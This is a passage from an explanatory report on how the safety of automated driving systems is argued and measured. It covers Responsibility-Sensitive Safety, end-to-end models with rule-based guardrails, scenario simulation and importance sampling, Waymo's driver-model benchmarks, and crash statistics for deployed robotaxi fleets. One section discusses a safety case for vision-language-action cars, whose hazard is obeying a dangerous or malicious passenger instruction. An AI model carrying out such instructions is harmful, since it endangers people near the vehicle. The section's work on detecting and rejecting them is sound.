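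Perception errors have a similar effect. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but the software reports 20 m/s, the safe distance is 34 metres, nearly five metres more than the checker requires.

A larger b₂ makes the theorem's braking assumption harder to violate but lengthens the gap. In the example, allowing for braking at 10 m/s² lengthens the gap to 34 metres, and allowing for a car that stops instantly lengthens it to 54. Other drivers would keep moving into such a gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out this trade-off and want regulators to settle the values. They allow different values for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, lists which assumptions such a safety model should make about other road users but does not set their values.

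Different settings for ice help only if the car can detect the ice. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk raised this kind of problem in a 2019 paper with Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company. Slopes, worn tyres and patchy friction all change how hard a car can brake, and the worst case is when the front car is on dry asphalt and the rear car is on ice. Allowing for every such case can make the car too cautious to be practical. This is the most damaging criticism of RSS as a guarantee, because the problem lies in the theorem's inputs and better mathematics cannot remove it.

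*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different objection: Mobileye wrote RSS as equations of motion without putting the rules themselves into a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. The paper supplies a logic of obligations and permissions, because the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lays further logical foundations and describes RSS more as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than as a way of driving. These two papers and the machine-checked proof of 2023 have largely answered the objection for cars following each other in a lane.

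The promise also concerns blame, whereas the European figure of 10⁻⁷ counts deaths regardless of fault. A car that obeyed RSS perfectly could still be in many fatal crashes if other drivers found its behaviour hard to anticipate. Mobileye's fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to take evasive action where it can if another driver fails to respond properly. But RSS requires this only if the manoeuvre stays within its limits towards everyone else, and it plans the manoeuvre using the simple prediction that the other car will keep braking or accelerating as it is now.

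RSS makes the statistical problem easier because engineers can estimate how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² and how often perception misjudges a gap, rather than how often a planner errs in every kind of traffic. They can get the braking figure from recordings of ordinary traffic. They still need a number for the car's residual risk, which the theorem does not provide.

### When the interfaces disappear

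The RSS formula needs the front car's speed and distance. A modular system has both in its list of objects, but an end-to-end system may never compute them in a readable form. Similarly, a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames can't be checked if the system doesn't report which signs it detects. Marco Pavone, who leads self-driving research at the chip maker NVIDIA, says that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can no longer use evidence about the parts to argue that the whole system is safe.

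Waymo addresses this by keeping some of the interfaces, so that both the checking layer and the engineers can read the objects and road features. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate". The readable outputs help to catch bad trajectories, but they are weaker evidence about the planner than they appear, because the planner also receives learned numerical codes from the perception model. It may therefore ignore a cyclist whom the system has listed correctly.

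NVIDIA, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, published a design for its Halos safety system in which an end-to-end model runs in parallel with a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning (NVIDIA, 2025). Safety guardrails, which also take account of anomalies and uncertainty, then either validate the end-to-end plan or substitute a fallback. NVIDIA uses a similar pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system does the core driving beside a "parallel classical safety stack". In 2026 NVIDIA described its guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, unlike Waymo's AI-based layer.

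Engineers can review such rules line by line, and retraining the large model does not change them. But the guardrails can respond only to dangers that the simpler system can detect. Developers adopt large models largely for scenes that simpler software cannot handle, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. If the end-to-end model misreads the officer's signal and keeps driving along a clear lane, the car may not break any rule about distances. NVIDIA's design document gives no figures for how often the guardrails intervene or how often they fail to.

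NVIDIA also offers a family of driving models, Alpamayo, which write out their reasoning as they plan. A passenger or investigator may find that text useful. It supports a safety case only if the developer can show that the trajectory follows from the written reasons, because a model can produce a sensible explanation alongside a bad plan.

Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end systems, relies less on explicit rules. The ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference advertised a talk, *Developing safe and scalable automated driving systems with end-to-end AI* (2025), on how Wayve addresses safety "without relying on traditional rules-based methods". In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that a developer can't just add data and hope that hallucinations go away. He says the architecture must remain trained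 end to end while also supporting a "behavioral safety case", one based on how the car drives.

Part of Wayve's evidence concerns data. According to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), the university and Wayve have developed a method for testing driving datasets against the ODD and presented it to the UN working party on automated vehicles. Such a test can reveal that a dataset lacks snow or roundabouts, but not what the model learned from the scenes it does contain. The rides that Wayve (2026) launched with Uber in London in September are supervised, so for now a person provides the last check.

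### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Vision-language-action models take text as well as camera images and produce driving actions and explanations, so a passenger can tell the car to overtake or turn around. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* covers a hazard that earlier driving systems did not have: the car may obey a dangerous instruction. The car has to refuse, for example, if someone tells it to reverse while a child is standing behind it.

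The paper builds a partial safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. It starts with a conventional hazard analysis, which lists five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, the analyst asks what would happen if a function failed and rates the risk.

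The analysis covers "safe events" as well as the hazards that a conventional analysis would be limited to. Safe events describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction. Without them, a car could satisfy the safety case by refusing every instruction. The paper provides two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. Engineers divide each claim by situation until each part is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it.

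The templates structure the argument clearly, but most of the difficulty is in the evidence. The method requires someone to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context, and the right label for "overtake now" can change within a second. This is the same specification problem that planning has, applied to language instructions. The case also claims that SimLingo processes information from its camera properly, which is far broader than a limit on missed stop signs and therefore harder to test. The case applies only to a simulator in which vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The paper calls the method an initial approach and leaves ambiguous or malicious instructions to later work.

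### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

Regulators have begun to ask whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own. In October 2026 Japan put a proposal to the UN working group on automated driving systems, which met in Sydney. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle regulation documents, Japan sees two benefits in end-to-end systems: they can respond flexibly to traffic, and they cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps.

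Its concerns are that outsiders can see little of how the system reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. The difficulty with reproducibility is partly practical. A trained network with fixed parameters should respond in nearly the same way to the same input, but the same input never occurs twice on the road, so engineers need a complete recording of the sensor data to reproduce the system's behaviour.

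The Tempe crash shows why the third concern is serious. Investigators could follow the software's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg, which led them to two design decisions that Uber could correct, discarding her earlier positions and delaying the brakes. With an end-to-end system, they might have only the input images and the output trajectory. They could edit the recording, for example by removing the bicycle, and see whether the car would then have braked. That would show which features mattered, but it would not identify a line of code or a requirement to change.

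Japan proposes that the working group first identify the main issues with end-to-end driving, then discuss and organise them, including whether such systems need specific requirements, and finally consider amending the UN rules. The proposal contains no requirements yet, so a manufacturer preparing a safety case for an end-to-end system has to work from rules that apply to every kind of ADS.

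## What simulation and scenario testing can show

A developer can test a car's driving regardless of what software the car uses, and a simulator lets the developer test dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. Engineers divide driving into scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. They run each scenario many times with small variations and count the crashes. To convert those counts into deaths per hour, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic and how severely its crashes injure people.

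### From simulated crashes to a risk

Op den Camp and de Gelder combine the three quantities in one formula:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash in it × severity of the crash)

With frequencies per hour and severity in deaths per crash, the result is in deaths per hour. The figures below are invented.

| Scenario | Times per hour | Chance of a crash | Deaths per crash | Deaths per hour |
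|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.002 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 10⁻⁸ |
| A person is lying on an unlit road | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is below the European figure of 10⁻⁷, and three quarters of it comes from the rarest scenario.

Severity is usually the most reliable input, because researchers have fitted curves of injury risk against impact speed to real crashes. The chance of a crash comes from simulation, so its accuracy depends on the simulator. Frequencies come from recordings of ordinary driving, which work well for common events such as hard braking but poorly for rare ones such as a person lying on the road. Suppose the figure in the last row comes from two sightings in two million hours of recordings. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency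 then runs from about an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. The total could be anywhere from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so it may or may not meet the limit. Frequency is the weakest input for rare scenarios, and a better simulator does not make it more accurate.

### Why adding up can mislead

The parked-car scenario shows why Ciuffo and colleagues, in the Joint Research Centre's guidance, warn against simply adding up residual risks that arise in rare conditions. Suppose engineers simulated the scenario only in dry daylight, where the chance of a crash is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 1% of these encounters happen in heavy rain at dusk, and the car crashes in one in a hundred of those, the true average is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, six times the figure in the table. Rainy dusks account for more than four fifths of that risk. A separate row for rain would fix the error only if engineers had tested rain and the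 hidden pedestrian together.

A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, so a developer who thinks of fewer dangers calculates a lower risk. Overlapping scenarios raise the calculated risk, because the same crash counts twice.

A system can also have an acceptable total risk but behave unacceptably in some scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, which a system poses in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, which is its average risk to society. For example, the car in the table meets the overall limit even though it hits one in ten of the people it encounters lying on the road.

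Under the guidance, a developer can still combine the risks of individual scenarios into an overall figure and compare it with a threshold, provided that the developer weights each scenario by how often it occurs.

### Sampling scenarios and replaying drives

Engineers have three main ways to get crash rates from a simulator.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sampling | A scenario, and how often each speed, gap and so on occurs in it | Chance of a crash in that scenario | Extreme values are rare in the data, and parameters may depend on each other |
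| Log replay | Recordings of whole trips, and the new software | Crashes that the new software would have had on those trips | Recorded road users do not react to the new software |
| Importance sampling | A model of ordinary traffic, and a more dangerous version of it | Crash rate in ordinary traffic, from far fewer runs | The dangerous version may leave out some kinds of crash |

To sample a cut-in, engineers describe it with parameters such as the gap, the difference in speed and the time the other car takes to change lanes. They draw values at the frequencies found in recordings and run the software on each draw. Trying every combination is impractical, since six parameters with ten values each make a million runs. Random draws avoid this, but crashes may be very rare. Estimating a crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ per run takes about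 300 million runs. The draws must also preserve links between parameters. If drivers who cut in at high speed tend to leave larger gaps, drawing speed and gap separately produces cut-ins that rarely or never happen on the road.

In log replay, engineers run a new software version on whole recorded trips. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method that Waymo used early on, simulating what would have happened each time a test driver took over if the driver had not. Waymo's 2019 data covered 6.1 million miles and included 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of them simulated.

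In replay, a recorded car will not slow down when the new software brakes ahead of it, a problem Mobileye described in 2017. Engineers can substitute simulated drivers who react, but the result then depends on how realistic those drivers are. Logs also contain few severe events. By the rule of three, ten million replayed hours without a death show only that the death rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even that bound is doubtful if the developer trained the new version on the same trips.

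### Making danger frequent

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then correcting for it. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, sets out the procedure in four steps. Engineers choose a more dangerous distribution of traffic, draw test cases from it, record which ones end in a crash, and calculate the ordinary crash rate by giving each crash a weight:

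crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum over all crashes of p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

For example, suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than five metres, and the car crashes in 1% of those and in no others. The true crash rate is then one per million cut-ins. If the simulator makes half of all cut-ins that tight, 10,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce as many crashes.

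Weighting is less reliable for longer drives. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every choice the simulated drivers make, and each driver makes many choices a second. If many drivers behave unnaturally, the weights vary so much that a few runs determine the estimate.

The best-known solution comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Feng, Sun and colleagues let almost all the simulated traffic behave naturally. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, because uneventful driving obscured the useful information.

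In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about 20,000 times as often in hostile traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the two crash rates agreed after the researchers weighted the results to account for the difference in traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. For trips of 25 kilometres on a three-lane highway, it took 1,800 runs instead of 1.7 million. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln with open-source driving software on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual cars. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

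These speed-ups apply to the crash rate in the researchers' model of traffic, which covered vehicle movements and road layouts but not weather. Because the surrounding cars were virtual, the track tests also provided little evidence about whether the Lincoln's sensors would have detected real ones. The method can also underestimate the crash rate, as it did when the team trained the network on crashes from its own increasingly hostile traffic.

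Later work has tried to improve both the simulated traffic and the search for failures. In 2023, researchers from the same group published a neural traffic model trained to reproduce how often human drivers crash or nearly crash. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning-based methods can expose failures. It proposes risk fields, which score danger continuously, so that training does not depend on rare crashes. Such a search helps find faults, but engineers can calculate a crash rate from the failures only if they know how likely each one is in ordinary traffic.

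### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests compare the car with an attentive human driver in the same emergencies, so they do not need those probabilities. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The human driver is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Waymo fitted its reaction times to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The test simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, although a human would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

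The tests covered more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle. In each, another road user did something surprising, such as jumping from the back of a delivery truck into the road. Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 groups. In every group, the car had to have no more collisions, and no more events with a high risk of serious injury, than the model. Good results with cyclists therefore could not make up for bad ones with turning cars, although strong and weak results within a group could still offset each other. The car passed, but the paper does not give the collision counts for each group.

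The result cannot go into the risk formula because the scenarios have no frequencies attached. Waymo also avoided adding many easy or impossible scenarios, since those would not separate good driving from bad. The tests leave out sensor failures, conflicts that the robotaxi starts, and any second collision after it swerves or stops.

One objection is that Waymo both built the benchmark and sets its difficulty by adjusting the model's reaction time. It uses a quicker model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, and says it tightens both over time. Some evidence suggests that the benchmark is demanding. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. The model avoided 10 collisions and removed 84% of the serious-injury risk, while Waymo's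 software avoided 12 and removed 93%. The model clearly did better than the human drivers in the original crashes, many of whom were impaired. The software's lead over the model is less certain, since a difference of two conflicts in 16 could easily be chance.

A more serious objection is that the model takes over the robotaxi's own approach speed, so the test measures only how well each reacts once the emergency begins. Suppose a child steps out seven metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h. If the robotaxi reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the child at 29 km/h. A model that brakes equally hard but takes 0.6 seconds to react hits the child at 39 km/h, so the robotaxi does better on the test. But a person who also took 0.6 seconds to react, and had approached at 20 km/h, would have stopped after 5.3 metres, before reaching the child.

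After a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company relied on its earlier driver model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Federal investigators are examining what appears to be the same crash, in which IIHS, an American road-safety institute, says a nine-year-old had minor injuries. Comparing reactions from the same starting speed cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

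In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which it developed with Delft University of Technology and published in *Nature Communications*. Outside researchers and peer review help to show that the model resembles human drivers, but how good a driver the car must match is a separate choice. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that a bad reference driver could let an unsatisfactory car pass.

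A regulator could impose a public model instead, but the existing ones are simple. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that RSS and the "careful and competent driver" model both follow fixed rules and handle only one to three road users. A workable compromise would be to keep a detailed model like Waymo's but have an outside body set its reaction times and approach speeds.

### Whether to believe the simulator

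Every simulated result assumes that the software would have done the same on a real road. The European guidance recommends checking each part of the simulator and then the whole. Engineers first reproduce a real drive along its recorded path and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data. They then compare what the perception software detects in each, and finally let the ADS drive and compare the outcomes. Ciuffo and colleagues add that these checks should use different scenarios from those used to tune the simulator. The checks apply only to the conditions they cover, so a simulator that matches reality on dry streets at 50 km/h is unproven on an icy motorway. A later section covers the credibility requirements in UN rules.

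Sensors are the hardest part to simulate for a car with learned perception. The simplest simulators give the planner a list of every visible object directly from the virtual world, so the detector never runs and the test includes none of its errors. Better simulators add missed and false detections at chosen rates. The most detailed ones trace how light, laser pulses or radar waves would reach the sensors, and feed the result to the real detector.

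Engineers can check a detailed sensor model in two ways. An explicit check compares simulated data directly with real data, for example by measuring how far each simulated lidar point is from the nearest real one. An implicit check runs the perception software on both sets of data and compares the objects it finds. The implicit check is essential for a neural network, which may respond to differences in texture or noise that people can't see.

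A simulator can match a detector's real average miss rate and still be bad at predicting which encounters are dangerous. Suppose that engineers recreate 1,000 real encounters with pedestrians, and that the detector misses 20 people in the real data and 20 in the simulated data. If only two of the missed people are the same, developers may spend months fixing problems that exist only in simulation.

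Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of its scenarios on a test track with the same software. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with the real one or further ahead. This makes the simulator pessimistic, which is the safer direction for an error. Because the car may hit something in these tests, Waymo runs them only with soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so the 52% of scenarios that involve another vehicle are not checked this way. Waymo also ran the full set of scenarios about ten times with the same software, and scores usually varied by no more than 1.5%. This shows that the results are repeatable, but not that they are accurate.

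Simulated drivers need checking as well. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on 3,279 human lane changes and then tested it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. Its designers meant it for controlling cars rather than for simulation, but a simulator that used it would produce many collisions that human drivers avoid.

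### Generative world models

A newer kind of simulator, the generative world model, is itself a neural network, trained on video and other recordings to predict what the car's sensors will record next, given what the car does. Wayve has built a series of them called GAIA, and Waymo has adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate both camera and lidar data. An engineer can use such a model to add snow to a recorded street or to generate a scene that no test car has encountered.

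Such models can make images far more realistic than hand-built graphics, and they can show the consequences of a different manoeuvre, which ordinary log replay cannot. But a realistic-looking scene may still behave wrongly. For example, if the model has seen few cars skid, it may show a braking car stopping too soon on ice. Developers want world models largely for extrapolating beyond the data they were trained on. The grading scale in the 2024 European guidance, which predates most of this work, gives its lowest mark to models that only fit data without representing the physics, because they have little ability to extrapolate.

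Engineers can test a world model by giving it the first seconds of a real recording and comparing the scene it generates with what happened next, both in how it looks to people and in how the car's detector responds. This works for ordinary traffic, but not for a tornado that no sensor-equipped car has driven near, because there is no recording to compare. How often an event appears in generated scenes is also not a reliable estimate of how often it happens on the road. If a car crashes in 3% of 10,000 generated scenes, its developer has 300 crashes to examine for possible faults, but can't use that percentage to estimate how often those crashes would happen on the road.

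### Scenarios nobody thought of

Even a carefully built scenario library can have large gaps. While preparing for San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo's engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on an event in which a test driver had taken over and another road user had caused the conflict. Kusano and colleagues report that 106 of them (25%) matched nothing in the library. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but measuring the remaining gap would require a new set of events.

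Statisticians have ways to estimate what a collection still lacks. One, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, uses the types of event seen exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all events seen

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprising events, and 30 types have appeared only once. About 3% of future surprises should then be of a new type. If the fleet has one surprise every 1,000 hours, it will meet a new type about every 33,000 hours. To keep deaths from new types alone below 10⁻⁷ per hour, no more than about one in 300 of these encounters can cause a death. The formula estimates how often new types occur but not how dangerous they are, so it cannot show whether this condition is met. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. If they count every unusual driveway as its own type,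 a much larger share of future surprises will look new.

Another method, which ecologists use to count fish, compares two independent searches:

total number of types ≈ types found by team A × types found by team B ÷ types found by both

If one team finds 60 dangerous types of scenario and another finds 50, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. But engineers with similar training tend to think of the same dangers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out anything that neither team could have imagined.

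Op den Camp and de Gelder propose pooling scenarios from several countries and companies, which would help with dangers that someone has already encountered. To find dangers that nobody has encountered yet, ISO 21448 recommends searching for new scenarios in real traffic and running long-term fleet tests. Simulation can extend what engineers learn on the road, but they can't estimate how often a new kind of danger occurs until someone has encountered it.

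## What the record of deployed fleets shows

Waymo's cars have driven far enough without a human driver for researchers to compare their crashes with those of people driving in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's public data page. Over that distance, they had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

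| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts. The human rates come from billions of miles of driving, so chance hardly affects them, but a biased benchmark could shift the results by more than the intervals suggest.

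Outsiders can check much of this. The crashes come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the list of crashes and the mileage. Waymo's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The serious-injury figure is the hardest to verify, because a crash counts only if police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury in their report. When Waymo can't obtain the report, it lists the crash as "unknown". If there were twice as many serious crashes as Waymo counted, the reduction would still be 90%.

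Waymo's page has focused on the most severe outcomes since June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The gains are smaller for minor crashes. In an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

### Making the comparison fair

The definition of a crash can reverse the result of a comparison with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars appear to crash 80% more often. But operators had to report almost any contact,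 and people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. After the researchers removed crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, 64 remained, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

Crash rates for fleets and human drivers also have to count the same unit. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. A fleet as safe as human drivers would look more than 70% worse if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

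Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where its driverless cars have covered few miles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where they drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, the comparison somewhat understates their safety.

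The vehicles should also be comparable. Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano told Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, that the team filters the human data by vehicle type, road and geography. The benchmark still includes older cars that lack modern safety features. Insurance data can help measure this difference.

### Crashes that nobody reports

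Police records omit many human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate:

human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

Waymo's 82% reduction compares its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a rate of 3.77 for human drivers. The police-reported human rate is about 2.56, and a correction for unreported crashes raises it to 3.77. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74%. If half of all human injury crashes went unreported, it would be 87%.

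| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |

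The correction matters most in Los Angeles, where the gap is smallest. Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits may differ between cities, so a national correction could be wrong for any one of them. Waymo does not apply the correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, and the overall reductions for those outcomes are still 82% and 95%.

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The differences between the cities' percentages therefore depend mostly on the human figures.

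### What the Insurance Institute found

Teoh and colleagues avoided the under-reporting correction by using the operators' descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each robotaxi crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They counted every "maybe" as a yes. By this count, Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

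The judgement is subjective, and it affects the result. If only the clear cases counted, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. But the operators' reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes counted, its rate would be about 44% below the human one. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since police can attend a minor crash without filing a report.

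Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin. The Austin result came from two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

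Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Geography is another likely cause, because the study's rate for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, where the streets are denser.

The two human benchmarks for injury crashes support this explanation. Without the under-reporting correction, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.3 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the institute's. The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is largest. Waymo's benchmark there is about 4.6 and the institute's is 1.27, so Waymo's current injury rate is 85% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the institute's. Waymo's benchmark is fairer in principle because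 it reflects the streets where its cars drive, but it relies on a model of where human drivers travel.

### The crashes that remain

The largest reductions are in crashes at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

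Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and a road user hit it from another direction in 24 others. Fault was mixed or unclear in four.

A car that brakes without reason can provoke rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes involving several operators' driverless cars, the driverless car hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. That ratio could result from driverless cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead, or from frequent abrupt braking that causes them to be hit more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. The interval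 for that estimate just includes no difference, so it doesn't prove an advantage, but there is no sign in it that unexpected braking has made rear-end crashes more common overall.

Outsiders judge these crashes from descriptions that the companies write. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions. The recorded damage showed that the ADS was the striking vehicle in 26 cases, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the crashes.

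The counts also miss some harm that a robotaxi may help to cause. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a freeway by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported the crash to the government, but its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which its own car makes no contact, because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that make no contact.

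### Empty cars and average drivers

About half of the driverless Waymos in the institute's reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. In Jang's sample, someone was injured in 44% of crashes with an occupied ADS vehicle and 14% of those with an empty one. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between ADS and human crashes. As a rough test, applying the injury rate for occupied cars to Waymo's data would lower the 82% reduction to about 72%. Also removing the under-reporting correction would lower it to 59%.

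Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of the fall in injury crashes, but it doesn't show how much safer each passenger trip is. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each mile with a passenger would require two miles of driving. The 82% reduction per mile driven would then become a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car that makes no empty trips.

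Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles unimpaired drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Both points are fair, so the record can't directly show whether Waymo matches a competent and careful human driver, the standard that several regulations set. The record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as driving past stopped school buses.

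### What insurance claims add

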